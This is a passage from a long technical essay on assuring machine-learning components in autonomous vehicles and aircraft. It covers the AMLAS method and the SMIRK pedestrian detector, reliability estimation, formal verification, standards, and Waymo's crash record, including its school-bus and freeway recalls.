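The York method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) first published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and the 2025 article by Paterson and colleagues describes it in a journal. Developers follow six stages alongside their normal work. Each stage produces evidence and comes with a template argument, which developers fill in with details of their own system. The completed arguments form the safety case for the component. If the result at one stage is bad, the team returns to an earlier one.

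Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK independently of AMLAS's inventors and published all 34 pieces of evidence the method requires. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

In the scoping stage, developers state what the component must do, in which system and under what conditions, without yet mentioning machine learning. SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. When the radar calculates that the car will reach an object in less than four seconds, the network examines the camera image. If it finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written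 rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

The requirements stage turns this into targets that engineers can measure on a network. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well here. AMLAS calls for at least performance targets, which set error rates, and robustness targets, which state the variations over which the performance must hold. For example, SMIRK's network had to identify 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres, whatever their size, appearance or upright pose. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from an acceptable rate of accidents, and then checked in simulation that it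 was adequate.

Data comes next, because it does much of the work that a specification does for conventional software. The developers write requirements under four headings:

- Relevance: the images resemble what the camera will see in use.
- Completeness: they cover the full range of conditions in the ODD.
- Balance: there are enough examples of each kind.
- Accuracy: the labels are right.

They then collect three separate sets of data, for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. For SMIRK, the team simulated eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios that varied speed, direction and distance. They added five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake. Three of the figures went into the development data, two into the internal test data and three into the verification data. The simulator provides each figure's exact position, which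 made labelling easy. Balancing the data was harder because the simulator's catalogue contained no girls or female road workers.

During the learning stage, developers record each design decision and the reason for it. The SMIRK team chose a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, with about 7.5 million parameters. The network reports a pedestrian when its confidence exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms but fewer misses. The team chose 0.448, which kept false detections in the development data to about one per thousand images. On the internal test data the rate was four times as high, mostly because the network classified cones and spheres as people, and it met the target only with the anomaly detector.

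The verification stage repeats the measurements on data that has played no part in development. AMLAS requires people independent of the developers to manage this data, and they should look for difficult cases. Engineers from another company tested SMIRK's network on 208,884 images, with these results:

| Measure | Target | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
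| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. However, their written requirement for sequences, which allows two or more misses in only 1 percent of sequences, is stricter than the target in their results. The network meets the written requirement on its own but not when combined with its anomaly detector.

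The anomaly detector also made SMIRK worse at its main task. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved the male construction worker, a figure that appeared only in the verification data. The anomaly detector had trained on three adults in casual or business clothes, and it rejected many images of the worker as unfamiliar, although road workers are within SMIRK's ODD.

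The same results also show that errors cluster strongly. The network alone missed about 0.14 percent of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002 percent of five-image sequences would have contained two or more, but the measured share was roughly 70 times as high.

In the deployment stage, developers put the component into the complete system and test the whole system. Problems can come from a different camera, or from a smaller computer that stores the network's parameters less precisely. For SMIRK, the team selected 25 of 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. The car never braked for a plain shape in the 13 scenarios that tested this.

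AMLAS extends this stage through the system's life. Developers record the assumptions the evidence depends on and monitor whether they still hold. Paterson and colleagues mention a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Clinical use revealed that it could recognise a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis.

### What such a safety case supports

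From the dependability perspective, this evidence shows that a careful team built a network that did well on the team's images. It does not show how the network recognises a person, so it gives little reason to expect the same results on other kinds of images. In a small example of what can go wrong, the construction worker walked through the same simulated world as the figures in the training data, but his appearance alone made part of the component fail.

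Supporters of AMLAS can answer that independent verification found the problem before anyone relied on the system, which is its purpose. The problem was visible in the numbers, even though the published conclusion does not address it. The team could now add construction workers to the training data and repeat the later stages. This answer works only for failures that the testers' data can reveal, so it does not help with a kind of pedestrian that neither the developers nor the testers thought to include.

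The measurements may also fail to match the hazards. Testers count a pedestrian detection as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Some of SMIRK's "false detections" were real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes the opposite case, in which a lane-keeping network accurately measures its distance from an old lane marking that is still visible after roadworkers removed it. The network makes no error by its own measure, but the car drifts into the next lane.

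Paterson and colleagues regard tracing requirements back to hazards as the main protection against this, and they advise developers to combine AMLAS with methods that analyse the whole system. They also list open questions: how to define precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid. These questions are central to the method because, if nobody can say why a certain amount and variety of data is enough, the safety case has a gap where a conventional one would rely on a specification.

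Engineers have nevertheless used AMLAS widely enough to show that it is practical. Paterson and colleagues report its use for a system that recommends sepsis treatment and for one that warns of wildfires. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, list driving systems whose developers have used AMLAS or related methods, including SMIRK and the part of Baidu Apollo that predicts how other road users will move. They argue that the existing safety cases do not fit newer driving models that accept spoken or written instructions, because a passenger may tell the car to do something dangerous, such as reversing towards a pedestrian. SMIRK's safety case was already large, even though its ODD had only one road and one pedestrian. Nobody has shown what a complete safety case would look like for a model that perceives, plans and follows instructions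 in a city.

### A failure probability, cell by cell

AMLAS organises the evidence but does not combine it into a probability of failure. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues propose a way to calculate one. Their model estimates the probability that a classifier will get the next input wrong, weighting errors by the operational profile, the mix of situations in real use.

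The method divides all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell *i*, the assessor estimates two numbers: *Opᵢ*, the probability that the next input falls in that cell, and *λᵢ*, the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. The overall probability of a wrong answer is then:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

A simplified example with three large cells and invented numbers shows how the sum behaves for a pedestrian detector:

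| Cell | Share of use | Probability of error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Dusk | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Rain at night | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0038 |

Rain at night accounts for one percent of use but more than half of the errors. If the shares of use shift in winter to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the total error rate rises to 0.0132, about three and a half times as high as before, although the network has not changed.

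The method carries the uncertainty in the estimates through to the total. Suppose the error probabilities come from 10,000 test images in daylight, 1,000 at dusk and 50 in rain at night, and the shares are exactly right. The standard error of the total is then about 0.0007, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0052 at 97.5 percent confidence. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 night images, so an assessor who wants a tighter bound should collect more of those.

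Real cells have to be much smaller than these, so that every input in a cell has the same correct label. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that, in image data sets, two images that truly belong to different classes always differ by at least some minimum distance. They estimate this distance from the data and make each cell smaller than that. They estimate the shares by fitting a smooth curve to a sample of operational data, and the error probabilities by testing the classifier on random points within each cell.

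They tried the method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier has to label points on a square, as if they were red and green traffic lights. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. They also made two data sets of their own, one with sparse training data and one with dense:

| Data set | Error on test data | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
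| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens problem, weighting inputs by how often they occur in use gives a higher error estimate than a plain average, because inputs are most common near the border between red and green, where the classifier makes its mistakes.

All three estimates are lower than the error on the test data, in one case by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the classifiers, and the way the method handles cells without data could also contribute. Many cells contain no data, so their correct labels are unknown, and the method labels each one with the classifier's own most common answer at random points in the cell. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues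 say they assume that the classifier does better than guessing in every cell. That assumption is hardest to justify for conditions in which nobody has collected data, which are the conditions that worry critics most.

For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. So for two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), the researchers compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and tested only a sample of cells. Testing one CIFAR-10 cell took 6.74 seconds. At that speed, even the 62,500 cells of the Siemens problem would take almost five days.

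The CIFAR-10 experiment also shows that two reasonable measures of error can move in opposite directions. When the researchers trained a network to resist small changes to its input, its error on test images rose from 8.5 to 16.3 percent, while the cell-based estimate of its error probability fell. An assessor would have to decide which figure to use in the safety case.

Dong and colleagues also show one way to set the target for a component. Their example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables, using a network to recognise six kinds of object. They used a HAZOP study to trace how a wrong label could lead the vehicle too close to an installation. They then turned such chains of events into a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. Engineers can use the tree to divide a tolerable risk for the whole vehicle among its parts.

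Critics concerned with dependability can object that the final estimate is only as good as its assumptions, which include a representative sample of operational data, correct labels, and inputs spread evenly within each cell. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not be representative, because developers usually collect training data in balanced proportions rather than the proportions of real use. They respond by making each assumption an explicit claim in the safety case, where reviewers can challenge it. This is better than reporting an accuracy figure without its assumptions, but the method's estimates are still far above the failure rates of critical systems. The lowest estimate in these trials was about one error in 200 inputs, for a problem with two-dimensional inputs.

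### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property for every input in some set, where testing checks only a sample. For neural networks, the usual property is local robustness. Take an image *x* that the network *N* classifies, and a small number *ε*. The proof establishes that:

*N*(*x*′) = *N*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*.

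If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.01, changing any combination of pixels by up to one percent of full brightness each cannot alter the label. Testing could never establish this, because there are far too many combinations to try.

These proofs become impractical as networks grow. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that some methods limit the number of neurons in the network, while others limit how many of the inputs may vary. It also points out that verification already struggles with conventional programs of several thousand lines, and that modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Paterson and colleagues judge that the methods do not scale to many of the networks in industrial use. Borg and colleagues used only tests for SMIRK because they considered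 testing much more mature for networks of that type.

A proof of robustness is weak evidence that the network perceives correctly, because a robust answer can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore use a stricter property called astuteness, which requires the answer to be correct as well as to stay the same. Checking astuteness requires the true label, so it can be done only on images that someone has labelled.

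The proof also applies only to the neighbourhood of a particular image. Dong and colleagues limit the size of a cell using a distance that, in the data sets they cite, is three to seven times the *ε* researchers commonly choose. Most of what a camera will see lies outside every checked neighbourhood, and an image of a person in an unfamiliar coat may differ from the nearest training image by far more than *ε*.

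Researchers have responded by proving properties more relevant to driving. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that models changes such as fog and determines how thick the fog can become before the network's output for a given image might change. In their example, the stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5 on the tool's scale. This result supports the safety case if the car will encounter only thinner fog, but it covers only the images in the verification set and depends on the simulated fog looking enough like real fog.

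A critic such as Rushby could accept all these proofs and still say they address the wrong property, because the one that matters, that the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one, has no formal definition. Supporters do not claim otherwise. Paterson and colleagues present formal verification as an addition to testing in cases where verification works. Dong and colleagues suggest using a proof in their cell-based model by counting the proven part of a cell as safe and the rest as failing.

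### The guarantee that may be achievable

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot provide a provable guarantee for systems with learned components. They also agree with the dependability perspective that one argument available for conventional software does not apply to neural networks. Assessors can support claims of very high reliability for a short, carefully verified program by arguing that it might contain no faults at all. Nobody can plausibly say this of a neural network, because its failures are too easy to find.

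Bensalem and colleagues propose aiming for a statistical guarantee, such as a high probability that the system will run for the next hour without failure. Engineers would analyse and test the whole system, using realistic simulation, and analyse the learned component separately. They would then need a rigorous way to derive a claim about the system from the component's error bounds. The proposal is a research programme, and several of the methods it needs have yet to be developed.

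Dividing a network's errors into three parts shows what better engineering could achieve. Estimation error arises because training did not find the best network of the chosen design. Approximation error arises because even the best network of that design is not the best possible classifier. Developers can reduce both in principle. The third part, Bayes error, comes from ambiguity in the task itself, as when two people label the same image differently. More training cannot remove it, although better sensors or more careful data collection may. Developers therefore cannot truthfully guarantee a failure rate for the component below the Bayes error.

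The gap was still open at the end of 2025. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) set out extensions to conventional safety assurance that would bring AI-based systems closer to the integrity of conventional ones. They say only that the extensions together "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

### What the standards ask for

Carmakers have to consider three documents. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming fault. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. Pedestrian detectors normally fail this way. Under ISO 21448, developers test known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. The SMIRK team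 followed this standard alongside AMLAS. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, and Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the disciplined development of a learned component "learning assurance" and issued guidance on it in 2024 and 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, were still developing a joint process standard for airborne AI in November 2026, according to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026). Grosvenor and colleagues report that EASA's guidance and the draft standard place learned components in a development process with independent verification. In their reading, both also call for an independently designed monitor, hard limits on what the component can do, and a human supervisor. They sell this kind of guarded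 design, so they have an interest in that reading. If they are right, aviation regulators want evidence about the learned component as well as these safeguards.

Standards of this kind leave the hardest decisions to the developer. Borg and colleagues found that ISO 21448 sets high-level requirements for a safety case, but each organisation must work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Bensalem and colleagues criticise current standards in general for the same reason. A company could therefore follow such a standard fully and still not know how often its detector will miss a pedestrian.

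Standards for conventional aircraft software also prescribe activities without measuring a failure rate, and defenders of the standards for learned components can argue that the accident record has shown this approach works. But those activities work on code that engineers can read, and the record took decades to accumulate. Learned components have no comparable record yet.

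## The case for judging the system by its operating record

Driverless taxis have begun to build their own operating record. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads without a human driver. People who would judge a system by its operating record consider these miles better evidence than any analysis of the car's neural networks, because they care about how often the whole system harms people in use, whatever is inside it.

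### Why count outcomes

Guarding or assuring a learned component involves estimating harm indirectly, from an understanding of the guard or from the component's performance on test data. Injuries per million miles directly measure the harm the system has done.

A fleet in service encounters each situation as often as it occurs where the fleet operates. Testers have to estimate these frequencies, known as the operational profile, but a taxi company gets the right mix of situations by carrying passengers, at least for the streets and hours it serves.

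The operating record covers the learned components, the maps, the guards and the staff who advise the cars remotely. It includes any crash that a guard causes by braking needlessly.

Judging a system by its operating record has a precedent in ordinary car safety. Waymo notes on its crash data page that researchers have long assessed technologies such as electronic stability control and automated emergency braking by their effect on crashes, sometimes pooling data on several manufacturers' versions.

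The drawback is that a new version of the software has no operating record, so something else has to justify its release. Waymo accepts this. It calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and says that their purpose is not to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Before each release, the company checks the new version against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and fleet operations. It explains in a safety case why meeting these criteria shows that there is no unreasonable risk, and later uses the crash data to help check whether the process worked. Waymo is the main example for this view, but it does not rely on the operating record alone.

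### Waymo's crash data

The miles come from five areas: Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in this table follow from its published percentages and differences:

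| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |

Waymo includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

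The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human crash rate in each area. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo has 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate in Los Angeles is only 2.49.

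### How the benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

They then divide the number of crashed vehicles, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles driven. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashed once in 100 miles would be just as safe as these drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if researchers compared it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

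The next step adjusts the human crash rate for crashes that never reach the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true rate. Waymo's figures need no correction because the company must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82 to about 74 percent. The correction is a national estimate and may not fit every city, but most of the difference remains without it. Waymo applies no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer in those comparisons than they are.

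The last adjustment is for where the cars drive, since crash rates are generally higher in dense districts. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and drive 20 percent of their miles downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. If a taxi fleet drives 70 percent of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have if they divided their miles as the fleet does. Waymo's researchers make this adjustment using small map areas. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

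### Results by type of crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, applied this method to the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo had 96 percent fewer of these collisions that caused an injury (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer that deployed an airbag (76 to 98 percent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent, as were secondary crashes. The researchers found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

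By June 2026, Waymo had driven almost five times as far, with similar results. These are Waymo's figures for the main types of injury crash:

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
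| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the benchmark. The figures do not show whether the Waymo car hit the other vehicle or was hit by it.

### How far to trust the comparison

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies it took part in. Waymo can reply that it must report its crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate discrepancies, and that it publishes the data others need to repeat its calculations. But the mileage figures come from the company. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on measuring deployed AI systems, explains why this matters, since a count of incidents cannot show how risky a system is without a measure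 of exposure. The paper adds that the federal crash reports may at first be incomplete or unverified.

Insurance claims offer a partial check. In a study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Old cars without modern safety features therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

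*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using company mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in federal reports from every operator of driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, they become a smaller share of the total. The results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes point in the same direction as Waymo's. They cannot confirm that driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

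The record contains few severe crashes, which limits what it can establish about them. The difference between 3 and 58 is much too large to be chance, but three cases provide little evidence about how serious crashes happen. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. Instead, it cites a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This may be useful evidence, but it depends on how realistic the reconstructions are.

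Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

The cars drive on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark therefore uses human driving in the same five areas, which makes the comparison fairer but limits it to those areas, none of which has much snow. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so its service had already expanded well beyond the areas in the data. Waymo argues that good results in its existing cities build confidence that the same release process will work in new ones. This is reasonable, but it relies on the quality of the process as well as on the record.

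Changes to the software present a similar difficulty, because the published figures combine every version since the service began. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes for useful statistics, and that its release process deals with the safety of each new version. But an update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had, as happened in August 2025.

### The school-bus failures

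When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. Drivers in Texas must stop and wait. Waymo's software already had features that kept its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released a version that changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users.

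Waymo explains the result in the recall report it later filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. This had not happened before the new version. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, so they drove all of those miles on software without this fault.

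A video from Atlanta brought the problem to public attention. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street, turned across the front of a stopped bus and drove past its stop arm, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and thought other incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

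The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review its bus camera recordings. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a school police official as saying that no bus driver had alerted the district. The recordings showed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

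Waymo's own monitoring had also detected the problem. The first incident the company later attributed to the fault occurred on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. Austin alone had documented 19 violations, so the fault may not explain them all.

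The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus pickup and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning," whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

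One later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, and its software prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

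The incident supports judging the system as a whole. A test of perception alone might have counted the car's decision to stop and ask for help as a success, but the complete system still drove past children boarding a bus. The five other vehicles show that human drivers break this law too, so Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers could be true even though its cars were committing violations.

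On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. It also notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that opening a query does not mean the agency has found the fix inadequate.

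The finding shows that violations continued after the fix, but not whether they became rarer. At two million miles a week, Waymo drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the faulty version's wide release and the completion of the fix. It drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026. Even if it had twice as many incidents in that half-year as in those nine weeks, its rate per mile would have been less than half as high.

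Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, because a car can only pass a stopped school bus if it encounters one. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Outsiders would need that number and the confidential incident count to judge how much the fix had helped.

### What an average can hide

A system can have an excellent average and still be dangerous in one uncommon situation. This example uses invented numbers:

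| Situation | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Driverless crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near stopped school buses | 0.1% | 4 | 40 |
| All other driving | 99.9% | 4 | 0.70 |
| Total | 100% | 4 | 0.74 |

The driverless cars crash ten times as often as human drivers near school buses, but their total crash rate is still 81.5 percent lower. Bringing their rate near school buses down to 0.70 would increase the overall reduction by only one percentage point, to 82.5 percent, so someone watching the total would not notice the fault appear or disappear.

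Waymo's real failures were even less visible in its crash data because they caused no collisions. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA. That crash is included in the count of injury crashes, but the school bus violations in Austin are not. Sorting crashes by type does not help, because categories such as "pedestrian" and "intersection" describe how people and vehicles collide, not whether a school bus was present.

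Defenders of the operating record can reply that it should include traffic violations and near misses as well as crashes. Such a record would have revealed the school-bus problem much sooner than injury statistics, and Waymo's monitoring did detect it within weeks of the wide release. But someone has to think of each kind of violation and find a way to count it. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations independently of Waymo, though few other traffic rules have dedicated cameras.

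Defenders can also argue that a fleet that prevents hundreds of injuries does more good than harm even with this fault. Whether that makes the remaining risk tolerable is a separate question from whether anyone knew about it. Waymo's crash record gave a good estimate of how often its cars were in injury crashes overall, but it did not reveal that they were unreliable around stopped school buses. An operational design domain (ODD) based on weather and road type might not have revealed this either, since the car on 12 January was on a dry city street in clear daylight.

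Waymo's cars also failed repeatedly in freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), they could enter these zones at speed because the software failed to recognise them or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. A later version of the report filed with NHTSA states that Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and started returning to freeways nine days later. In November, California barred the company from freeways after three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. Paoletto reports that the state cited recurring incidents despite Waymo's corrections. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had involved no injuries or collisions, and restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. The published comparison excludes freeways, so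 any injuries in these incidents would not have changed the 95 and 82 percent reductions it reported.

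## How much testing and experience can prove

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are enough to show that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do in the same places. They provide much weaker evidence about deaths, and are far too few to show that the cars are as reliable as an airliner's critical systems. These limits are statistical, and the three views differ on what engineers may add to the operating record when it is not enough.

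### The required rates

Aviation regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to the familiar limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system failing at this rate would have about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

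About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or a little over 10 per billion miles driven. A self-driving car that met a target of one death per billion miles would be about ten times safer. At an average of 30 mph, that target is 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which is 30 times the limit for airliners.

The public may want more than that. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, compared with about 3,200 from all traffic now. If people expect driverless cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the target becomes roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, close to or beyond the airliner limit.

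### What failure-free hours show

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of *λ* per hour, and testers run it for *n* hours without a failure. The probability of this result is e^(−*λn*). To predict how the system will perform in future, a Bayesian statistician starts with a prior and updates it with the test result. The prior is a probability distribution that expresses what people believed about *λ* before the test.

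Littlewood and Strigini represent ignorance with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *n* failure-free hours, the updated distribution of *λ* is *n*e^(−*nλ*). Averaging the chance of surviving another *m* hours over this distribution gives:

P(no failure in the next *m* hours) = ∫ *n*e^(−*nλ*) e^(−*mλ*) d*λ* = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9 percent chance of surviving the next 10,000.

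Testers can also ask how high the failure rate might be. They look for the rate at which *n* failure-free hours would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

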